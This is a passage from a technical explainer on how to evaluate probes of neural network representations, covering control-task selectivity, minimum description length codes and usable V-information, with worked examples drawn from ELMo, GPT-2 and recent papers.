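Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. It lowered the selectivity of the two-hidden-layer part-of-speech probe from 4.2 to 3.4 but raised that of the bilinear probe from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for part of speech.

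Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. A linear probe predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe can more easily identify them there and use memorised tags. Probes with a hidden layer were also more selective on the second layer, for both part of speech and dependency edges. However, a bilinear probe for dependency edges was more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2. According to the Stanford NLP Group post, the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents part of speech better.

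One comparison in the same experiment could easily have led to a false report of absence. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through a network with random weights to get a baseline that had learned nothing about context. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on this baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so the second layer seemed to add nothing about part of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the baseline and 8.8 on the second layer. They concluded that the probe relied less on word identity in the second layer and therefore had to be using something that ELMo had learned. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the probe still scored 88.2% on the control task with the second layer and could recognise most words.

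### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues called it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the information or the probe learns the task. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a probe that learns the task shows that the representation contains the information, so they advised using the best probe available. They also saw no reason to penalise memorising, because knowing a language involves memorising many words.

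They also objected to the design of the control task. A real word can be ambiguous, as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word a single tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. The table returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag is right for 13% of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4%, without any learned weights. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at imitating this table.

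Pimentel and colleagues read Hewitt and Liang's two examples as arguments for stronger probes. The probe that mislabelled "Systems" was still more accurate overall, so they expect a simpler probe to mislead more often. On ELMo's second layer, they reply that a difference found only with a linear probe shows that part of speech is more accessible there, and that finding no difference with the other probe does not show that the information is missing.

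Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy. They rearranged the equation that links mutual information to the probe's shortfall, D:

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + D$$

A low cross-entropy can come from a large I(Y;R), which corresponds to a rich representation, or from a small D, which corresponds to a probe that has learned the task well. But all layers that lose no information have the same I(Y;R), equal to I(Y;X). Any difference in cross-entropy between two such layers is therefore a difference in D, which depends on both the representation and the probe.

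The same reasoning clarifies what the control task measures. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the control labels as independent of R. This is true on average over all the ways of drawing the tags, but a probe trains on a single draw. Once the draw is fixed, the word determines its control label C, and R determines the word, so H(C|R) is zero and the control probe's cross-entropy consists entirely of its shortfall, $D_C$. The difference between the two cross-entropies is

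$$H_q(C \mid R) - H_q(Y \mid R) = D_C - D - H(Y \mid R)$$

The last term is constant for lossless layers, so selectivity measured in bits compares two shortfalls. It is high when the concept is much easier for the probe to learn than an arbitrary list of tags.

Zhu and Rudzicz argued that selectivity and the information gain of Pimentel and colleagues are nearly the same criterion. They trained probes in more than 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish and reported that the criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, respectively. These are similar to the correlations between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of the same criterion, but a researcher who picked probes by selectivity would often pick different ones by information gain.

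### Control accuracy depends on the representation

The control score is supposed to isolate what the probe can do by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. They compared a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and their own method, which trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the text so that the language model itself outputs the label.

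| Model | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | Hidden layers | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

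Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the model was random, so it reflects the representation as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe's control accuracy was instead higher on the untrained baseline (75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2%). Unlike the random model, their baseline kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only what came after them, which left the words easy to recognise.

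Li and colleagues also found that two reasonable tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. Prompting was the least selective method on the trained model, but on the random model it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. They do not fully explain the disagreement. Random weights may prevent prompting from working at all, in which case its low score there is weak evidence of how little it memorises on a trained model.

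### Trading accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed in part with both sides. They argued that a researcher who looks only for accuracy learns about the language, as the equality theorem implies, but that looking only for simplicity gives absurd results. For example, among the simplest linear probes, one-hot codes beat BERT on part of speech. Much of the task depends on the word alone, and a dictionary that returns each word's usual tag scores between 72% and 87% in the five languages they studied.

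They propose training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how much accuracy a representation offers across the range of complexity. They measured complexity by the size or rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, or by how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels. Unlike a control task, this last measure shuffles labels over individual occurrences of words and scores the probe on its training data.

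Part-of-speech tagging still gave strange results. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the weights. On dependency parsing, where the probe finds the governing word for every word in a sentence, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText. BERT was ahead in every language but Marathi, where it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that researchers need harder probing tasks. They also warned that the choice of complexity measure affects the findings, so the frontier doesn't fully settle how simple a probe should be.

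### Controls for other shortcuts

Safety probes rarely label single words, so a control based on word types often makes little sense for them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 study of how models count letters, rejects control tasks because a probe can't get the answer from a word's identity. That is true only if the test words are new to the probe, since a word's letter counts never change and a probe could memorize them. Other researchers have designed controls around the shortcuts in their own data.

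In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step on 25 tasks and recorded the activations at each token of the reasoning. They copied each recorded vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, but a probe could use a token's position in the reasoning as a shortcut.

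Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. One gives all vectors at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so that only the position's success rate remains predictable. For Llama, probes reached an AUROC of 0.62 on the first control and 0.55 on the second, so the real probes were detecting much more than position.

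Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used selectivity to reject false discoveries. A probe that had to name an object's colour could put the right word among its top ten guesses more than 82% of the time by learning which colours are common. Nadaf used the control task to identify six such cases and discarded their scores.

### What selectivity implies about absence

Selectivity guards against false discovery, and a low value means only that the probe's success is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that with low selectivity, "we cannot tell" whether the probe relied on spurious features. The one-hidden-layer probe for dependency edges was correct on 92.3% of words but had a selectivity of −0.7, which does not imply that ELMo lacks information about syntax.

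*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a similar case in the Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative for two properties of a sentence's grammatical tree, a word's depth in the tree and the length of its dependency arc. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so random word tags are easier for a probe to learn than the true labels. But selectivity for both rose steadily as the models trained, so the properties were becoming easier for probes to read even while selectivity was below zero.

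Choosing probes for high selectivity makes false reports of absence more likely, because such probes are simpler or train on less data and miss concepts that a stronger probe would find. For part of speech, the loss in accuracy was small. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was the most selective of the three probes with default settings, but it got 11% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for the probe with two hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

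Mehrafarin and Konstas's linear probe for Qwen did little better than chance on Causal Judgement, a set of questions about what caused an event. Its AUROC was 0.52, and its selectivity was −0.02 against one control and 0.04 against the other. Yet each vector's label is the outcome of running the model's later layers on it, so the difference between recovering and failed vectors must affect what those layers compute. When the researchers averaged each question's recovering vectors, subtracted half the average of its failed ones, and rotated the model's state toward the result, accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. They needed the correct answers to sort the vectors, so the 86% doesn't measure what Qwen can do unaided. The difference between the two groups may vary from question to question, which a single linear probe for the whole task would miss.

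Researchers still draw conclusions about absence from low selectivity. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed vision-language models for the answer to multiple-choice questions and reported selectivity below 10% at the position where a model feeds a latent vector back to itself. The paper takes this as consistent with the position carrying "no answer-specific structure". But the control assigned a random answer to each question, so if the test questions were new to the probe, it could only guess on the control. Low selectivity would then mean that the linear probe scored less than about ten points above chance on the real task, and the control would add no evidence of absence beyond that low accuracy.

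A high score on the control task is a weakness when a probe succeeds on the real concept, but it is useful when the probe fails, because it shows that the probe could read word identity from these vectors and had enough data and capacity to learn an arbitrary rule. The concept is then harder for the probe to read than word identity. A probe that fails on both tasks may just be too weak. Control tasks test only whether a probe can read word identity, so they can't replace a positive control, in which the researcher adds a known signal of the kind she is looking for. A probe that scores 50% on both tasks has the same selectivity as one that scores 92% on both, so a researcher who wants to argue for absence should report the two accuracies separately.

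## Description length: how much effort reading takes

A linear probe and a probe with a thousand hidden units can reach the same accuracy on a concept, and so can a probe trained on a hundred examples and one trained on a million. Accuracy does not measure this difference in effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring it with description length, or codelength. This is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

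In their set-up, Alice has n representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The researcher only calculates the length of this message and doesn't send it. If Alice and Bob know nothing about how the labels relate to the representations, Alice can treat all K possible labels as equally likely and use log₂K bits for each. This is the uniform code, which uses 1 bit per label for a yes/no concept.

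A shared probe allows a shorter message. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) sets out, any set of probabilities defines a code that spends −log₂q bits on an outcome with probability q, give or take one bit. If Alice and Bob both have a probe q, the labels cost

$$L_q = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q(y_i \mid r_i)$$

which is n times the probe's cross-entropy. But Bob does not have Alice's probe, and the message has to pay for it somehow. Otherwise the probe could be a table of all the labels, and the rest of the message would cost nothing. Voita and Titov use two methods of payment.

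### Paying for the weights

The direct method is to send the probe's weights and then the labels, but at full precision the weights take far too many bits. Voita and Titov's main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and takes vectors of 1,024 numbers as input, so it has about two million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, while the uniform code for the roughly 950,000 labels in the training data takes about 5 million.

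Most weights don't need that precision, and the variational code exploits this. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α over weights, the prior. Alice then describes a distribution β over the weights in place of exact values, wide for a weight whose value hardly matters and narrow for one that must be right. The codelength is

$$L_{\mathrm{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)$$

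The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β is a normal distribution with the same mean. If β has a standard deviation of 0.01, describing the weight takes about 5.9 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes about 0.46 bits, and if β is the same as the prior, it takes none.

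The researcher trains the probe by minimising the whole expression, so a weight becomes precise only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the weights. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours weights of zero, so training removes units that save fewer bits than they add. The size of the remaining probe is a second indication of how complicated the rule is.

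### Paying for the examples

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them train a probe on that block and, because everything else is identical, they end up with the same probe. Alice uses it to send the next block, both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they continue until Bob has everything. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, and so on up to t_S = n, and q_s is the probe trained on the first t_s labels, the codelength is

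$$L_{\mathrm{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 q_s(y_i \mid r_i)$$

For example, suppose we send 1,000 yes/no labels, half of them "yes", in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, using a representation A. The first block takes 1 bit per label. A probe trained on those 100 labels encodes the next 100 at 0.9 bits each, a probe trained on the first 200 encodes the next 200 at 0.7 bits each, and a probe trained on the first 400 encodes the last 600 at 0.4 bits each. The total is 100 + 90 + 140 + 240 = 570 bits, compared with 1,000 for the uniform code.

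The table compares A with two other invented representations. The last column gives the cross-entropy on new texts of a probe trained on all 1,000 labels.

| Representation | Labels 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–400 | 401–1,000 | Codelength | Final probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 570 bits | 0.30 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 750 bits | 0.30 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1,009 bits | 1.00 |

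A single probe trained on all the labels would do equally well on A and B. The online code is 180 bits longer for B than for A because the probe needs more examples before it can predict the concept from B. For C, the online code is slightly longer than the uniform code because probes trained on a few hundred labels learned accidental patterns and made confident predictions that were wrong.

Voita and Titov also report compression, the length of the uniform code divided by the codelength, which is 1.75 for A. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which looks for features of speech sounds in models of word forms, uses the same ratio to compare datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) defines compression as the inverse of this ratio, so A would score 0.57 and lower would be better.

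A learning curve plots a probe's loss on unseen examples against the number of examples it was trained on, and the online codelength is roughly the area under that curve. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the description length of the final model to be the part of this area above the curve's final level, so a simple model is one that can be learned from few examples. This description length is 570 − 300 = 270 bits for A and 750 − 300 = 450 bits for B.

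Codelength also fits the equation that splits a probe's cross-entropy into the true uncertainty and the probe's shortfall. On average, a label costs H(Y|R) plus the shortfall D of whichever probe Alice uses to send it, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\mathrm{online}}] = n\,H(Y \mid R) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i$$

Among layers that lose no information, codelength differs only in its second term, the sum of the shortfalls during learning. This makes it a candidate measure of the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues wanted the field to define. Codelength is a poor estimate of mutual information, however. For A, the online code gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 bits per label, while the final probe gives 0.7.

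### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task, which gives every word type a random tag. They used the probe with two hidden layers. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits), and the uniform code would take about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
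|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the random tags was 1.7 times as long. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, which determines its random tag but not the real tag of an ambiguous word. Voita and Titov's conclusion that accuracy is wrong here and codelength is right is a little unfair to accuracy, because the random tags are easier to predict at layer 0 once the probe has memorised them. Their code is longer because memorising them takes many examples.

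The variational code gave similar results, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones at layer 0, and 85 and 470 at layer 1. At layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by hand.

The best layer for part of speech depends on whether we use codelength or selectivity. A linear probe has higher selectivity at layer 2, but the code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 because word identity is harder to read there, as the longer code for the random tags confirms. The codelength for the real tags is not adjusted for how easily word identity can be read.

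The researchers also tested how much the results depend on the set-up. With one random seed, accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was higher at layer 2 (97.48% against 97.38%). The codelengths for the two layers stayed well apart over five seeds. The researchers then tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones with eight of the ten probes, while the code for random tags was longer with all ten. The online code for real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits at layer 1 and between 107 and 116 at layer 2. The code for random tags was less stable, ranging from 275 to 438 kilobits at layer 0. All ten probes were multilayer and trained with the same optimiser, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the codelength of a linear probe would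 compare.

Voita and Titov's other baseline was a copy of ELMo that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. They compared it with the trained model on seven tasks, using a different probe that takes whole phrases as input. Results for four of the tasks are below, with online code lengths again in kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy at layer 1, trained / random | Code, word embeddings | Code, trained layer 1 | Code, random layer 1 |
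|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Semantic relation between two nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% / 90.7% | 60 | 51 | 65 |

For part of speech, the random network came within 2.1 points of the trained one in accuracy, but its code was 53% longer. Mutual information would be the same for both networks if neither loses information. The gap in code length was sometimes narrow, and it reversed in one of the 28 comparisons. On the last task in the table, the variational code at layer 2 was 54.3 kilobits for the random network and 56.8 for the trained one.

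### Rankings that change with the amount of data

The online code's length is the area under the learning curve up to n examples, so it depends on n. If the learning curves of two representations cross, the one with the shorter code on a small dataset can have the longer code on a large one. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection and illustrates it with an invented example. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the label with random errors, and the other is the raw string.

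Suppose that d is 100 and that the noisy label is right 90% of the time. It costs 0.47 bits per label however much data there is. With the raw string, a learner can do no better than guess until it has about 100 examples, and it can then work out the secret positions exactly by solving a system of linear equations, after which labels cost nothing. With 50 labels, the noisy representation has the shorter code, about 23 bits against 50. With 1,000 labels it costs about 470 bits and the raw string about 100. (This assumes a learner that solves equations. A neural network would probably need far more examples to find the rule.)

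The same thing happened with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues measured codelengths for part of speech on a small and a large dataset, in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

| Labelled words | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,400 | 52,600 | 65,500 |

The word embeddings look best with 461 words but are clearly the worst with about a thousand times as many. Voita and Titov's results were stable across probes and seeds, but they all came from large datasets. Probes for evaluation awareness often train on a few hundred texts. They predict a yes/no label, which takes fewer examples to learn than 45 tags, but a ranking of layers from so few examples may still change with more data.

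Whitney and colleagues proposed that the researcher first decide how good a probe has to be and then measure what it costs to get there. She sets a target loss ε. Surplus description length adds up the loss above that target as the probe learns:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\left(0,\; \ell(i) - \varepsilon\right)$$

where ℓ(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. Sample complexity is simpler: the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the target. Neither depends on the size of the dataset, provided that it is large enough to reach the target. For ELMo and a target of 0.1 nats, the probe needed about 238,000 labelled words at layer 1 and about 475,000 at layer 2. At layer 0 it didn't reach the target with all the data, and the measure returned "more than 474,838".

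With a target of 0.5 bits, representation A from the invented example has a surplus of about 130 bits and B has about 250. C's surplus is about 500 bits so far and will keep growing unless the probe improves, so that figure is a lower bound.

The target loss has to be attainable. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of yes/no prompts, no probe can get below 0.47 bits on those labels. A target of 0.3 then makes the surplus infinite for every representation, and the concept seems absent from all of them. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model directly on the raw input and using its loss as the target, which guarantees that the target can be reached from the text. They acknowledge that their measures, like codelength, still depend on the probe and training procedure.

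### Description length and large language models

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied an online code to scores derived from five language models, not to the models' activations. The scores come from "highlight explanations", which rate how much each input word contributed to an answer. The researchers gave the models passages that contradict what they had learned, such as one that places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A probe then predicted from the highest scores whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. Across all their tests, Sun and colleagues found that widely used gradient-based scores were of little help, and that accuracy fell for every method as passages got longer. An explanation method can yield uninformative scores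 even if the model's layers encode the distinction between the two sources.

Fine-tuning, which continues training a model's weights on new examples, raises a similar question about effort. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, ask whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Before fine-tuning, a model that has the ability but does not show it can score the same as a model that lacks it. The researchers care about the difference because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

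Their measure is the online codelength minus what the final model would need for the same number of new labels:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\mathrm{online}} - n\,\ell_{\mathrm{test}}$$

where ℓ_test is the final model's loss on unseen examples. Surplus description length in its original form needs the best loss that any model of that kind could reach, which is usually unknown, and this excess description length replaces it with a loss that the researcher can measure. In the invented example it is 270 bits for A, 450 for B and 9 for C. Donoway and colleagues prove that it is zero on average when the labels are random, and never negative on average as long as training does not make the model worse on new data. The paper supports its claims with proofs and simplified models of learning, and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

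They also stress that the measure depends on the training procedure. A higher learning rate may give a better final model but a longer code, because early predictions are worse. The same must hold for a probe's online code.

### When the code is no shorter than the uniform one

Suppose a probe for "this is a test" gives the same result as representation C, 1,009 bits for 1,000 labels. The result supports the claim that this kind of probe, trained this way, found nothing useful in the number of examples it had, but not claims about other probes or larger datasets. The total can mislead even about this probe.

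Whitney and colleagues trained probes on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, using the raw pixels as one of three representations. With 60 images, the codelength for the pixels was 147 nats, longer than the 138 nats (60 × ln 10) of a uniform code. Yet the probe trained on all 60 images had a loss of 1.54 nats on unseen images, against 2.30 for guessing. Probes trained on the first few images had presumably assigned high probability to wrong digits, and their losses outweighed the later gains. With 31,936 images, the loss on unseen images fell to 0.10 nats. A researcher who saw only the codelength for 60 images could have reported that the pixels contain no readable information about the digit.

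It therefore helps to report the code length of each block as well as the total. If four blocks take 1, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.85 bits per label, the total in the invented set-up is exactly 1,000 bits, but the last block shows that the probe was learning. Even the last block gives limited evidence, because the probe used to encode it has seen only 400 labels, or half of the data in Voita and Titov's scheme. The loss of a final probe trained on all the data shows whether the concept became readable only with more labels.

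Some concepts take many examples to learn because they have many parts. Donoway and colleagues compare this with collecting coupons until one has the full set. Suppose that 50 unrelated, equally common cues can mark a prompt as a test, and that a probe has to see a cue once to learn it. The probe then needs about 225 test prompts on average to see every cue, and until then it will fail on some. A concept can also be hard to detect because it is rare. If the probe can read a balanced label in only 5% of prompts, it saves at most 0.05 bits per label on average, or 50 bits in 1,000 labels. The probe's early mistakes can easily add more bits than that, even though those prompts may be the ones that matter.

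When labels are unbalanced, a probe's code length should be compared with n·H(Y) bits, the length of a code that uses only the label frequencies, rather than with the uniform code. If only 5% of answers are deceptive, a probe can ignore the representation, assign every answer a 5% probability of being deceptive, and use about 0.29 bits per label. Its compression relative to the uniform code is then about 3.5, even though it uses no information from the model. A probe that does no better than the label-frequency code has extracted nothing from R.

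With sample complexity, a researcher can state a negative result as a claim she can defend. For representation C, she can report that a probe of this kind needs more than 1,000 labelled examples to get below 0.5 bits. This can be true even if the layer preserves the whole text, and collecting more examples either refutes it or raises the number.

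## Usable information: what a limited reader can extract

A probe's codelength depends on how many labelled examples it sees and which rules it can express. Extra examples don't help a linear probe predict whether two signs agree, because no weighted sum expresses that rule. Usable information, also called V-information, measures what a reader limited to certain rules could extract with unlimited data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines it by replacing the unlimited reader in the formula for mutual information with the best reader from a set the researcher chooses.

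### The definition

That set is the predictive family, V. Each function f in the family takes either a representation r or an empty input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every label. All linear probes together make up one family, and all probes with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units make up another. The family's uncertainty about Y, without and with the representation, is

$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\right] \qquad H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right]$$

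where "inf" stands for the lowest value that members of the family can reach or come arbitrarily close to. These V-entropies are the cross-entropies of the best members, averaged over the whole distribution of texts and not over a sample. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$$

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader be free to ignore its input, a condition they call optional ignorance. Formally, if some member of the family returns a distribution P for some input, the family must also contain a member that returns P for every representation and for the empty input. A linear probe meets this condition because setting its weight matrix to zero makes its output depend only on the constant b.

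Because the reader may ignore R, usable information is never negative, and it is zero when R and Y are independent. To see how it could be negative without this condition, take a family whose only rule is to answer "yes" with 90% probability if the first coordinate is positive, 10% if it isn't, and 50% on an empty input. If the label is a fair coin flip independent of that coordinate, the rule's expected log loss is 1 bit without the representation and 1.74 bits with it, so the usable information would be −0.74 bits. A reader who could ignore R would answer "yes" with 50% probability with or without the representation, and the usable information would be zero.

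For the usual probes, $H_V(Y)$ equals the ordinary entropy H(Y), since the constant alone can reproduce the label frequencies. Usable information then fits the equation that splits a probe's cross-entropy into the true uncertainty and the probe's shortfall:

$$I_V(R \to Y) = I(Y;R) - D_V$$

Here $D_V$ is the smallest shortfall that any member of the family can achieve. Usable information therefore never exceeds mutual information, and it never falls when the researcher enlarges the family. Layers that preserve the whole text have the same mutual information, so their usable information can differ only because of $D_V$. A probe trained on a few hundred examples usually has a larger shortfall than $D_V$, so its score is only an estimate of usable information. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that tighten with more data and simpler families.

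### Two familiar special cases

If V contains every possible function, one of them returns the true probability of each label given each representation. Its shortfall is zero, so usable information equals mutual information.

A much smaller family gives the statistic that researchers already report when they probe for a number, such as a year or a person's age. Let the reader predict Y by linear regression and put a normal distribution with a variance of ½ around its prediction ŷ. The cost of a prediction, in nats, is then

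$$-\ln f[r](y) = (y - \hat{y})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \pi$$

Subtracting one entropy from the other cancels the constant and leaves the variance of Y minus the average squared error of the best linear regression. This difference equals the share of variance explained multiplied by the variance. Suppose the ages of a model's users have a variance of 200 and the best linear probe leaves an average squared error of 50. The probe explains 75% of the variance, and the usable information is 150. If the same ages are measured in decades, the variance is 2 and the usable information is 1.5, but the share explained is still 75%, so the share is the better figure to compare across studies.

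### How computation creates usable information

Suppose that an army intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Xu and colleagues make the example exact with RSA, an encryption scheme in which anyone may know the key that encrypts. Given unlimited computation, the plain text and the encrypted text determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with any label Y. But if V is a class of ordinary language-processing models and t is the decryption algorithm, then

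$$I_V(t(X) \to Y) > I_V(X \to Y) \approx 0$$

Decryption has created usable information, although by the data-processing inequality, processing cannot create mutual information. The proof of that inequality relied on the reader being able to compute R from the text by running the model, which a limited reader may be unable to do. The inequality still holds for usable information when applying t and then any member of V gives another member of V. For example, a linear map followed by a linear probe is still a linear probe. A layer can therefore make a concept easier for linear readers to extract only through its non-linear steps or by bringing in information from other positions.

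Unlike mutual information, which is symmetric, usable information also depends on direction, so its notation has an arrow. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. If V contains only fast algorithms, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product carries about the primes.

### The exclusive-or case

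The smallest example is a pair of random signs, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that no linear probe can compare. Let Y be "yes" when the signs differ (exclusive or). Together, the two signs carry the full 1 bit about Y.

A linear reader computes a score $z = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + b$ and answers "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Four cases are equally likely.

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | $b + w_1 + w_2$ |
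| −1 | −1 | no | $b - w_1 - w_2$ |
| +1 | −1 | yes | $b + w_1 - w_2$ |
| −1 | +1 | yes | $b - w_1 + w_2$ |

The two "no" scores average b, and so do the two "yes" scores. For either label, the loss is a convex function of the score (its curve bends upward), so two scores spread around b have an average loss at least as high as two scores at b. The best linear reader therefore sets both weights to zero. Since half the labels are "yes", it also sets b to zero and gives each label a probability of one half for every input. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the usable information is exactly 0.

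Now suppose the next layer computes the product $s_1 s_2$, which is −1 when the signs differ and +1 when they agree. Two hidden units are enough, because the product equals $|s_1 + s_2| - 1$ and an absolute value is the sum of two units that set negative numbers to zero. A linear reader with the score $-k\,s_1 s_2$ is then right every time. Its cross-entropy is log₂(1 + e^(−k)) bits, which is below 0.01 when k is 5 and approaches zero as k grows.

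| Representation | Mutual information | Usable by linear readers | Usable with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two signs | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Their product | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A researcher who probes the earlier layer with a linear classifier can correctly report that linear readers cannot extract Y from it, however much data they get. She would be wrong to say that the model lacks the concept there, since the next layer computes it from the same two numbers. A claim that information is absent has to name the family of readers it applies to, which the subscript V in the formula specifies.

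Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to remove information about attributes such as race or gender from features, typically by training the features against a neural network that predicts the attribute. Xu and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, this training minimises the information usable by that network's family. They then tried to predict the attribute from such features with other families of neural networks on three standard datasets. The features usually hid the attribute from the family used in training, but leaked it to others.

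### Usable information in a single case

Usable information is an average over all texts, so it can hide the prompts that a safety researcher cares about most. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for one case, pointwise V-information:

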